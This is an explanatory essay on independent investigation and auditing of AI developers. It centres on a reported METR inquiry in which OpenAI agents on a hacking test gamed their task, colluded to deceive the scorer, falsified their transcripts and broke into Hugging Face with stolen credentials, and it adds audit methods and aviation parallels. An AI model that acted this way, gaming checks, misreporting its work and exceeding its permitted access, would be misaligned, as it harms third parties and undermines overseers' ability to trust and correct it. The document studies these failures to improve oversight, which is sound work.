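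OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into that way.

OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. But on 8 July some agents, mostly ones with impossible tasks, noticed other agents' activity on the new server and began to leave messages there. About 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing the test and expected an automatic scorer to check their records and fail them for cheating. Hundreds of them joined projects to deceive the scorer.

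On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online. The next day hundreds of agents dropped other projects to break into the company's servers and look for clues about the scorer. About 700 agents took part in total. METR couldn't establish why many of them stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions, and the incident also compromised credentials on four other platforms.

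About 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. OpenAI had switched off Sol's filters against hacking for the test. As far as METR could tell, the check that the agents feared didn't exist in OpenAI's version of the test, so they could have got full marks by handing in the flags.

The impossible tasks, the shared server and the long running times were contextual factors, and the mistaken belief about the scorer was a cognitive factor. A system factor may have contributed, since an OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to work together in certain situations. At the organizational level, OpenAI restarted large hacking tests three days after its agents had brought down a server, and an investigator would want to know who judged this safe and on what evidence.

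### Three investigators and six days

OpenAI invited outsiders to examine the incident. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at its offices over three visits. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the records the investigators read were from 7 July or later.

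Under the agreement, the investigators would not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned remedies, as well as the agents' further intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators could therefore describe what the agents did at Hugging Face and the reasons the agents wrote down, but not explain why OpenAI had produced agents that behaved this way or why its staff didn't stop them sooner.

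Their findings changed a great deal as they got more records:

| Visit | Agent transcripts | State of the findings |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | A clearer view of the agents' reasoning, but doubt about how sophisticated their coordination was |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A history of the large joint projects, and proof that agents had falsified parts of their own records |

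The investigators tested whether the transcripts were complete by picking random messages from the agents' message board and looking for the agent that wrote each one. With the smaller set of transcripts, they could trace only 3 of 15 messages about the attack to the agents that wrote them. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and concluded that the set covered roughly 30 per cent of the agents' activity. OpenAI had chosen those transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion.

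For the last visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for any agent that had used the message board. The investigators then linked 99 of 100 sampled messages to agents in the new set. With a sample of that size, the true share could still be about 95 per cent, and many transcripts had small gaps. But a report based on the earlier set would have used less than a third of the evidence and missed the falsified records.

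METR found that at least 96 agents, about 7 per cent, had made their transcripts show a different command or result from the real one. All the cases it noticed were small, obvious trials. According to their written reasoning, the agents were trying to fool the scorer, and METR found no case of tampering to deceive people. But an agent that can fool a scorer this way could also mislead an investigator, and METR couldn't rule out that it had missed subtler changes.

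#### AI agents as readers

Many transcripts were millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long, far more than three people could read in six days. So the three gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the attackers.

These readers made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were examining. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and had given the change a harmless-looking description. One reader's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second reader suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change.

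METR saw no sign that the models reading the transcripts had lied, but it wasn't confident it would have noticed. Future investigators could use models from several developers and plant known cases of misconduct among the transcripts to see how many each model misses. METR came across one such test by accident, when its search for falsified records missed those of the agent that had founded the message board.

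#### What the agents were after

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand the scorer. The usual explanation in July, which The Decoder also reported, was that they did it to steal the answers to the test. But the agents could already produce the flags, and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution to steal.

The two explanations suggest different remedies. If the agents had wanted answers, OpenAI could have reduced the danger by storing them more securely. That would have done little about agents that already had the answers and were trying to hide how they got them. Removing impossible tasks from the test might have helped more.

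The evidence on motive is less clear than the conclusion suggests. METR's AI readers examined 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. They found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them, and an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89. They judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 per cent, and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. METR didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and it thought the two motives were often hard to separate. The conclusion about motive is therefore more reliable for the group than for any particular agent.

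METR also found strong evidence that the agents often recognized they were acting outside the task. Some expressed ethical doubts, but these rarely stopped them. A search for agents that tried to warn a human found none, though three to six briefly considered it. Clearer instructions alone would probably not have prevented the attack.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. METR says that, except where the text notes it, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR also admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some drafting and editing decisions. It stands by its conclusions, but readers can't tell which decisions were affected.

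### METR's proposal for deeper investigations

On 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for investigations of this kind. METR wants developers to keep systematic records of incidents in which agents act against people's intentions, and to investigate the worst in depth. It also wants independent researchers to lead these investigations or at least review them closely.

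The proposal has two groups of questions. The first covers the agents' behaviour, including the conditions in which it occurred, the safeguards in place, any deception or collusion, and whether the agents would have gone further. The second covers what caused the behaviour, including whether particular training runs rewarded it and whether the developer's remedies would address that cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so it suggests that narrower inquiries could establish basic facts sooner.

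The OpenAI investigation was one of these narrower inquiries, and its access fell well short of the full proposal:

| Access in the proposal | Access at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts by the last visit |
| Interviews with staff | Detailed conversations with nine researchers |
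| Search the training data for similar incidents | None, because training was out of scope |
| Remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes | None, for the same reason |

OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the attack, and said that even its own researchers couldn't use it. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it prevented the most direct test of any explanation, which is to change one condition and run the model again.

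The proposal also covers how investigators should share their findings. Under the OpenAI agreement, METR could always publish the scope and terms of its work, so readers can at least see which questions it was not allowed to answer.

METR has also agreed to investigate incidents at Anthropic. As of 5 November 2026, its list of publications included two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report but no results from that investigation. In October, METR reported on a subject that the Hugging Face inquiry had left out, OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. It said that one of its employees and one from Redwood had tested the system for three weeks and found a number of new weaknesses.

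### The National Transportation Safety Board

The NTSB can investigate without being invited. It began in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA. Congress made it fully independent in 1974, because an investigator inside the department might hesitate to criticize its rules and inspectors. In the Alaska Airlines case, the NTSB was free to name the FAA's weak oversight as a contributing cause.

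The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can inspect wreckage and records and can issue subpoenas, which legally require people to produce evidence or testify. It also relies heavily on the companies involved. Under its "party system", an aircraft maker or airline lends specialists to the investigation because they know the equipment best. The companies help collect facts and can propose conclusions, but they don't write the board's analysis. The board excludes lawyers and insurers from the companies' teams.

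The arrangement lets companies promote explanations that suit them, as Boeing did when it argued that a pilot had caused the Pittsburgh crash. A RAND study of the NTSB around 2000 warned about such conflicts of interest and advised the board to use more outside experts. The board can punish parties that break its rules. In June 2024 Boeing gave journalists unpublished details of the Alaska investigation, so the NTSB cut off the company's access to the information investigators were gathering.

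Federal law bars the use of reports by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) as evidence in lawsuits for damages. This lets the board concentrate on prevention instead of legal fault and gives companies less reason to dispute the wording of its reports. Victims can still sue, and they can use the factual reports of individual investigators, which don't contain the board's conclusions about the cause.

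The NTSB can't order anyone to follow its recommendations. The Secretary of Transportation has to answer those addressed to the department within 90 days, but may refuse to carry them out. By the board's own count, recipients have adopted more than four in five of its recommendations, but adoption can take decades. The board recommended automatic systems to prevent train collisions in 1970. Congress required them in 2008, after a crash in Los Angeles killed 25 people, and railways finished installing them in 2020.

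### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has tried a similar body for computer security. President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up the next year with members from government and private companies.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's most important report, in 2024, examined how hackers linked to China read the email of senior American officials in 2023. The hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to forge credentials for the accounts. The State Department noticed the intrusion because it paid for more detailed logs than most customers had. Microsoft considered 46 explanations for the theft and told the public that the key had probably leaked after a software crash. It later found no evidence for this, but corrected its statement only after the board repeatedly asked about it.

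The board never learned how the hackers got the key, but it concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft accepted responsibility, and its chief executive told staff to put security first and tied part of senior managers' pay to it. The company had started a security programme before the report and had since suffered another serious breach, so the report was not the only reason for these changes. But it gave customers and Congress a much harsher assessment of Microsoft than the company had published about itself.

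The board had serious weaknesses. It lacked subpoena power, so companies could refuse to cooperate. Its members had other full-time jobs, some of them at Microsoft's competitors, and had to withdraw from cases where they had a conflict of interest. The board completed three reports but never published one on the 2020 attack on users of SolarWinds software, which Biden had ordered it to review first.

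The board also had no law of its own to protect it. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, including this one, and the board's investigation into Chinese hackers' access to American telephone networks was left unfinished.

### The case for an AI accident board

In 2017, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman suggested a National Algorithms Safety Board, an AI version of the NTSB. Ezell and colleagues ask governments to build secure reporting systems and develop the capacity to investigate causes, but they don't design a board.

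An investigation doesn't need a large sample of accidents. The NTSB solved the rudder problem by studying two crashes and a near miss. AI investigators do have fewer comparable cases than aviation investigators, who know what normal flight looks like and can draw on thousands of past accidents. An attack by 700 agents had no obvious precedent. But minor AI incidents are plentiful. The Decoder reports that METR's study of four AI companies in early 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. A board could investigate the most instructive of these instead of waiting for a disaster.

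A harder problem is that AI changes faster than aircraft. A 737 may fly for 25 years, so a finding that takes four years can still prevent crashes, but a developer may replace a model within months. An AI board would therefore need to publish early findings and revise them, as the NTSB does when it issues a preliminary report about a month after a major accident. METR published its report four weeks after reaching its agreement with OpenAI, which shows this pace is possible for a limited inquiry.

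Developers can also object that a board would expose trade secrets, private conversations and methods of attack. METR still gave a useful account of the incident after OpenAI removed details of how it had trained the research model. The NTSB handles similar conflicts under rules that protect trade secrets, and it publishes transcripts of cockpit recordings but not the audio. But OpenAI had the final say over what non-public information appeared, even though it was the company under investigation. An AI board could hear a developer's objections and then decide itself what to publish.

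A board that held records from every leading developer would be an obvious target for theft by spies. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, although it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. A board could reduce the risk by examining the most sensitive records on the developer's premises, as METR did.

The shortage of experts may be the strongest objection. Few people can investigate a frontier model, and AI companies pay them far more than a government agency would. Ezell and colleagues warn that officials allowed to see confidential records may lack the skill to interpret them. However, three people produced the Hugging Face report in six days on site, with help from OpenAI's staff and from unreliable AI readers. METR also raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so money for this work exists outside the companies. A board could start with a small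 permanent staff and borrow specialists from developers under rules like those of the party system.

These replies make a stronger case for a small board that investigates a few incidents a year than for a copy of the NTSB, which has about 400 employees. The fate of the cyber board suggests the new board should have its own law, its own staff and the power to demand evidence. It should also be able to order a company to preserve records and, where safe, the model itself, as soon as an incident comes to light.

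Such a board would probably add the most by investigating organizational causes, which METR's agreement with OpenAI largely excluded. A finding about how a company decided to restart a test after a warning could apply to every model it builds afterwards, while a finding about one model's behavior may be out of date within a year.

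## Auditing a development decision

An auditor could have examined OpenAI's decision to restart its hacking tests after the July 2026 server outage even if no attack had followed. The auditor would ask what the staff had learned about the outage by then, which company rule applied to a restart, who approved it, and whether anyone who disagreed had the power to stop it. The same questions apply when a developer trains a larger model, gives employees an unfinished one, releases a model, or pauses work on it.

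Tests of a model alone can't show whether the decision to release it was sound. One company might skip the tests its own rules require and release a model that turns out to be harmless. Another might test carefully, follow a sensible rule and still release a model with a flaw that no available method could have found. Anyone who judged only the models would prefer the first company, although it is more likely to release something dangerous if both companies keep working as they did.

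Some choices leave little trace because nobody formally made them. If training continues after a worrying test result, a manager may have decided to go on, or the result may never have reached anyone with the authority to stop training. The auditor should examine both possibilities, since the second may reveal a worse problem in the company.

### The steps of an audit

Suppose a developer's rules allow at most 100 employees to use a new model until the company has tested it for dangerous capabilities and the head of safety has approved wider use.

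The auditor fixes the criteria before seeing any results. The criteria can come from law, industry standards and the company's own policies. In California, law and company policy overlap because SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors write down their questions and their standard for success in advance, so that they can't adjust either to fit what they find. They also want auditors to choose their own methods instead of using only the ones the company prefers.

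The next step is to list every relevant decision in the period, including exceptions to rules and choices to continue after a warning. The auditor draws a sample from this list. In the example, the sample includes the launch of a model to 2,000 employees on 3 June.

For each sampled decision, the auditor collects the records as they stood at the time, such as test logs, release checklists, approvals and messages. The head of safety's approval is dated 5 June and the tests finished on 9 June, so neither can have informed a launch on 3 June.

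In separate interviews, the head of safety says she signed only after learning that employees were already using the model, and the product manager says he didn't know he needed her approval. Interviews like these show how people make decisions in practice. The auditor should also talk to anyone who objected and anyone who would normally have had a say but wasn't asked.

The auditor then repeats the most important analyses, from raw data where possible. Here, the tests give about the same scores as the company reported, so the early launch probably did no harm.

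Before finishing, the auditor shows the company a draft. The company can correct errors and add evidence, and the final report should include its objections so that readers can judge them. This company replies that the launch was a "preview", which the rule doesn't cover. The auditor checks the policy's history and finds that someone added the exemption for previews on 11 June. According to Brundage and colleagues, if the company had refused to show that history without a good reason, the auditor should have counted the refusal against it.

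The auditor concludes that the company broke its rule and that the head of safety had no way to block a launch. Six months later, the auditor returns to check whether the company's computer systems now prevent wide access without the head of safety's approval. A promise to remind staff of the rule would be much weaker evidence of change.

### How many decisions to check

Suppose the developer made 40 decisions in a year and 4 of them broke its rules. If the auditor examines 10 at random, the first violation has a 30 in 40 chance of falling outside the sample. If it does, the second has a 29 in 39 chance, and so on:

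30/40 × 29/39 × 28/38 × 27/37 ≈ 0.30

The auditor therefore has about a 30 per cent chance of missing all four. Larger samples reduce that chance quickly:

| Decisions examined | Chance of missing all 4 violations |
|---|---|
| 5 | 57% |
| 10 | 30% |
| 20 | 5% |
| 30 | 0.2% |

Finding no violations in a random sample of 10 of 40 decisions is weak evidence of good conduct. Even if 9 of the 40 broke the rules, the auditor would have about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none of them. The audit report should state this limit alongside the result.

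If there are only 40 decisions, the auditor may do best to read them all. If that would take too long, the auditor can examine every high-stakes decision, such as each public release and each exception to a safety rule, and a random sample of the rest. Only the random sample can show how common violations are among the less important decisions. The company shouldn't choose the sample or learn of it early enough to alter the files.

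### Decisions missing from the list

An incomplete list causes more trouble than a small sample. Suppose the company leaves three of the four violations off its list, so that the auditor receives 37 decisions, including one violation. A random sample of 10 now has a 73 per cent chance of missing that violation. Even if the auditor reads all 37 decisions, they will report a violation rate of less than 3 per cent, when the true rate is 10 per cent.

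The auditor can calculate the error from a small sample and reduce it by reading more files. But if the list of decisions is incomplete, a larger sample doesn't correct for the missing ones, and the auditor can't tell from the list that any are missing. The missing decisions are also unlikely to be typical, because an employee who bypasses the approval process will probably also skip the form that would have put the decision on the list.

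The remedy is to check the list against records kept for other purposes. Bills for computing power can reveal a large training run, and changes to employees' permissions can reveal an internal launch. Accountants similarly search payments made after the end of a financial year for bills that the company should have recorded earlier. METR checked for missing transcripts in a similar way in the Hugging Face investigation.

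Computing records are useful here only if they are complete. Brundage and colleagues call tracking a company's computing use "compute accounting" and acknowledge that it is technically difficult. They expect auditors in less thorough audits to take claims about computing use on trust.

### Looking at the whole company

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's models and software, its computing hardware, and how its people make decisions, so that they don't judge the company by one component. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

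They describe several ways in which a correct finding about one part can mislead readers about the company:

- The auditor examines the best-known product, but the company also runs internal models with fewer restrictions.
- The model stays the same, but the company changes a filter or gives the model a new tool after the audit.
- Each component is safe when tested alone, but the combination isn't.
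- The public product is secure, but a thief can copy the model from the company's training systems.

An example of the first problem comes from Anthropic, which uses classifiers (automatic filters) to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 until April 2026 these filters did not run on conversations with contractors. Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 risk report. An auditor who tested only the public version of Claude during those months could have found the filters working and wrongly concluded that Anthropic ran them on all conversations.

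### Four levels of assurance

An audit based on three weeks of testing deserves less confidence than one based on years of access, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Their cost estimates are very rough, and their dates for the upper two levels assume that large investments begin soon after January 2026.

| Level | Time and cost | Main access | What the auditor takes on trust | Expected to be feasible |
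|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one system, its written reasoning, some internal documents and key staff | Most of what the company says | Already in January 2026 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Decision records, samples of training and test logs, information on past incidents, staff in several departments | That unexamined areas resemble the sample and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 |
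| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data, safety-related messages, authority to examine any decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Logs that reveal tampering, hardware, unannounced inspections | That nobody has invented a wholly new evasion technique or found an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027 |

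Audits at the lower end rely partly on trusting the company, as an outside assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5 did. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" of questions for OpenAI. The answers made METR more confident that its test results weren't misleading, but that added confidence is justified only if OpenAI knew the facts and answered truthfully.

Auditors routinely read approvals and compare them with what staff say happened only at AAL-2 and above. At AAL-2, an auditor would typically conclude that the company followed its release procedure for a particular model. At AAL-3, auditors would review major decisions as the company makes them. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the most advanced developers.

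The upper levels aren't yet feasible, partly because auditors have no reliable way to confirm that a company has disclosed every training run. They would need computing records that the company couldn't falsify and secure ways to examine valuable models without being able to steal them. Developers have tried one such method, but only on small systems that they don't use in their products. AAL-3 would require several accredited auditors, an oversight body, and payment from someone other than the company. For AAL-4, auditors would also have to test hardware for tampering and would probably need help from governments.

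Audit findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions each finding depends on, such as the model version and safety settings. A finding would lapse or drop to a lower level when those conditions change. Auditors would review a company's governance once or twice a year, examine training runs and releases as they occur, and monitor fast-changing systems automatically. There is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a new review.

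How long an audit finding about a decision stays valid depends on what it claims. It will always be true that the invented company broke its rule on 3 June, but a finding that its approval process now works could become false as soon as the head of safety leaves.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's work for Anthropic is the longest series of outside reviews so far. METR's *Updates* lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026:

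| Review | Subject | METR's judgement | Access and redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Agreed that the risk was very low | Saw the report with and without redactions |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Agreed that the risk was low, but wanted more analysis | Saw the report without redactions |
| May 2026 | Automated research, in the February report | Agreed that the risk was very low, but found the evidence in the report inadequate | Received other non-public material |
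| October 2026 | Misalignment, in the August report | Agreed that the risk was low, but questioned the method | Used only the internal report; Anthropic redacted nothing |
| November 2026 | Automated research, in the August report | Agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought a warning threshold might have been crossed | Saw extensive internal data; Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in a related assessment |

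*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was the company's first report on the risk of sabotage, meaning that a model acts on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic presented the report as practice for obligations it might later have under its own safety policy. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic also meant the report's conclusion to cover some future models.

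In March METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February and 3 March versions of the report on Opus 4.6. According to an automated summary by PulseAugur, METR was concerned that the model might recognize tests and behave differently in them, and that some misaligned behaviour might have gone unnoticed.

#### Right conclusion, weak evidence

The most critical review came in May. Anthropic had argued in February, based partly on a survey of how people used the model, that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also pointed out that AI could speed up research dangerously before fully automating it. A later version, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*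 (2026), still found the report's support for its conclusion inadequate.

METR nevertheless accepted that the risk was very low, because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do research in important fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated one. Without this evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

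The later evidence helps to show that the release of Opus 4.6 was safe, but an audit of the decision to release it would have to treat that evidence differently, because the people who approved the release in February didn't have it. They may have had other good evidence that Anthropic left out of the report. To find out, an auditor would need the file they used.

#### A threshold and 1.97

The October review was the lightest. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. According to a heading in thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

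The November review went much further. Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then the company plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to monitor everything inside its own AI development. Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold therefore affected which precautions it should already have taken.

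In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

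METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold. The comparison of the public and private versions matters as much as this result, because only someone with access to both could have found the difference in tone.

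METR also estimated how fast Anthropic was improving its models in October. Over 11 weeks, it held about 15 interviews with staff and saw unreleased models' test scores and data on training. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the public report at length, METR's best guess was that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

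METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that this information could help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He also called the information commercially sensitive. METR could at least disclose that its conclusions depended on redacted evidence, so readers know they have to rely on its judgement.

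This access is closer to AAL-2 than AAL-1 by Brundage and colleagues' standards. But the work covered one question rather than the whole company, and Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

### METR's report on four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published on 19 May 2026, covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March. METR designed the exercise to assess companies at regular intervals, whether or not they were releasing a model, so it can cover periods when a company uses a model only internally.

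METR organized its evidence under means, motive and opportunity: what harmful actions the agents could take, whether they might attempt them, and whether they could succeed despite the companies' safeguards. It found that agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They did much worse at tasks that required stealth or strategic judgement.

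The evidence on motive included 44 incidents in which agents had knowingly exceeded their instructions. These came from public documents such as system cards, private reports by the companies, and METR's own tests. METR scored each incident on two scales (*Progress Report March*, 2026). One measured how far the agent had knowingly gone beyond what the user intended, for example by breaking out of a restricted environment. The other measured what it had done to avoid detection, such as lying to the user or erasing evidence.

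METR concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits to finish the task or appear to finish it. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain long-term power. Without usage figures, the 44 incidents can't show how often such behaviour occurs, and the companies chose which private incidents to report.

The four companies could redact or anonymize their own information but had no right to approve the final report. METR acknowledges that the project was not designed to provide "robust accountability". Because METR depends on good relations with the companies, it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly supported nor important to its conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

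#### Did METR audit any decisions?

In the five reviews, METR mainly examined whether the evidence supported Anthropic's conclusions. In November it also checked whether Anthropic might have reached a threshold in the company's own policy. The Frontier Risk Report assessed what agents could do inside four companies. METR's summaries of this work don't mention tracing a decision to release or use a model from the first test result to the final approval, or asking who had objected.

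Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders that appoints some of the company's directors, can request an external review of a risk report. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the Trust had not requested one for the August report.

Newer arrangements may not fill the gap either. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, but their first studies examine how models behave and how well safeguards work, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

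### The Boeing 737 MAX

Even a reviewer with legal power can miss a bad decision when the evidence is spread among many people. The Boeing 737 MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could automatically push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail.

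At first, MCAS worked only at high speed, and only when two kinds of sensor indicated an extreme manoeuvre. It could move the stabilizer by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. In March 2016 Boeing extended it to lower speeds, where it could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees and relied on a single sensor measuring the angle of the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly.

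Several groups held part of the information needed to see the danger:

- Boeing assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and react within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing didn't tell the FAA.
- The FAA's flight test staff knew that MCAS had become more powerful. A government inspector later found that key FAA certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training requirements did not.
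- Boeing asked those training officials to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and they agreed while they still thought it worked only in rare high-speed conditions.

The FAA also relied on Boeing employees it had authorized to check the plane on its behalf. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91 certification plans to Boeing. In an internal survey that year, 39 per cent of the authorized employees who responded said they had seen possible undue pressure.

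The FAA certified the plane in March 2017. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings triggered MCAS on flights in Indonesia and Ethiopia, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people. Investigators of the first crash also blamed maintenance errors and the crew's response, but MCAS played a central part in both crashes.

An auditor could have found the problem more easily by identifying everyone at Boeing and elsewhere whose approval depended on the design of MCAS before the March 2016 change, and asking each group which version it had considered. The safety assessment and the training decision both needed to be reviewed again after that change. Checking whether Boeing had submitted the required documents would have been less likely to reveal the problem, because the file was extensive.

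AI auditors can use the same method. Suppose a developer tests a model that can't use the internet, approves it for internal use, and gives it internet access a week later. The auditor should check whether the people who approved the model knew about the change and whether anyone repeated the tests.

### Judging a decision after the outcome

Once people know that something went wrong, they tend to think it was more predictable than it was. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people about a city that could pay for precautions against a flood. Of those who had to decide in advance, 24 per cent wanted the precautions, while 57 per cent of those who learned that a flood had occurred thought the city had been negligent not to take them. Telling people about hindsight bias made no significant difference.

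Reminding auditors to be fair is therefore not enough. One reviewer can prepare the file as it stood on the day of the decision, and others can judge it without learning what happened next. This won't work for a famous incident, because the reviewers will already know the outcome, so the auditor should also include similar decisions that ended well. If reviewers find OpenAI's July restart reckless but approve ten other restarts made on equally thin evidence, knowing about the attack has probably influenced them.

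Developers can help auditors by recording their reasons and estimates before they act. If a developer puts the chance of a serious incident at 2 per cent, for example, the auditor can examine that specific estimate whether or not an incident occurs.

Criticism made after an accident can rest on what decision-makers knew beforehand. In December 2018, after the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS, part of the plane's flight-control software. The FAA let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The FAA could reply that it had sent pilots instructions and expected a fix within months, so the risk in the meantime was much smaller than the lifetime figure. An auditor could test that reply by calculating the risk for those months and asking how confident the FAA had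 been that pilots would follow the instructions.

### Rules that nothing can break

If a company promises to release models only when the risks are "acceptable", and it alone decides what is acceptable, it can't violate the promise. Laws can make this problem worse. SB 53 penalizes large developers that break their own frameworks, so a precise promise exposes them to more legal risk than a vague one.

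The auditor can test each rule by trying to describe a decision that would break it. If no such decision exists, the auditor should report the rule as unauditable and not credit the company with complying with it. The auditor can then judge the decision under audit against an outside standard, such as common practice at other developers.

Numerical thresholds don't remove the problem completely. Anthropic's threshold of two years' progress in one is much clearer than "acceptable risk", but METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the October speed-up includes values above and below it. A company could solve this by deciding in advance which measurement counts and what happens when the result is uncertain. For instance, it could introduce the extra precautions once there is a one in four chance that it has crossed the threshold. An auditor could then check whether it had introduced them, even if nobody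 could establish the exact speed-up.

### Compliance without safety

After the MAX crashes, Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the plane had met the certification rules, but it was still unsafe. Similarly, if an AI developer's rule requires one test of whether a model helps with biological weapons, the company can comply by running a weak test and recording a pass.

An auditor should give separate verdicts on whether the company followed its rule and whether the rule was good enough, because a combined verdict would let a good record of compliance hide a weak rule. The second verdict requires more judgement, and two competent auditors may disagree on it, so the report should explain the reasons for it in detail.

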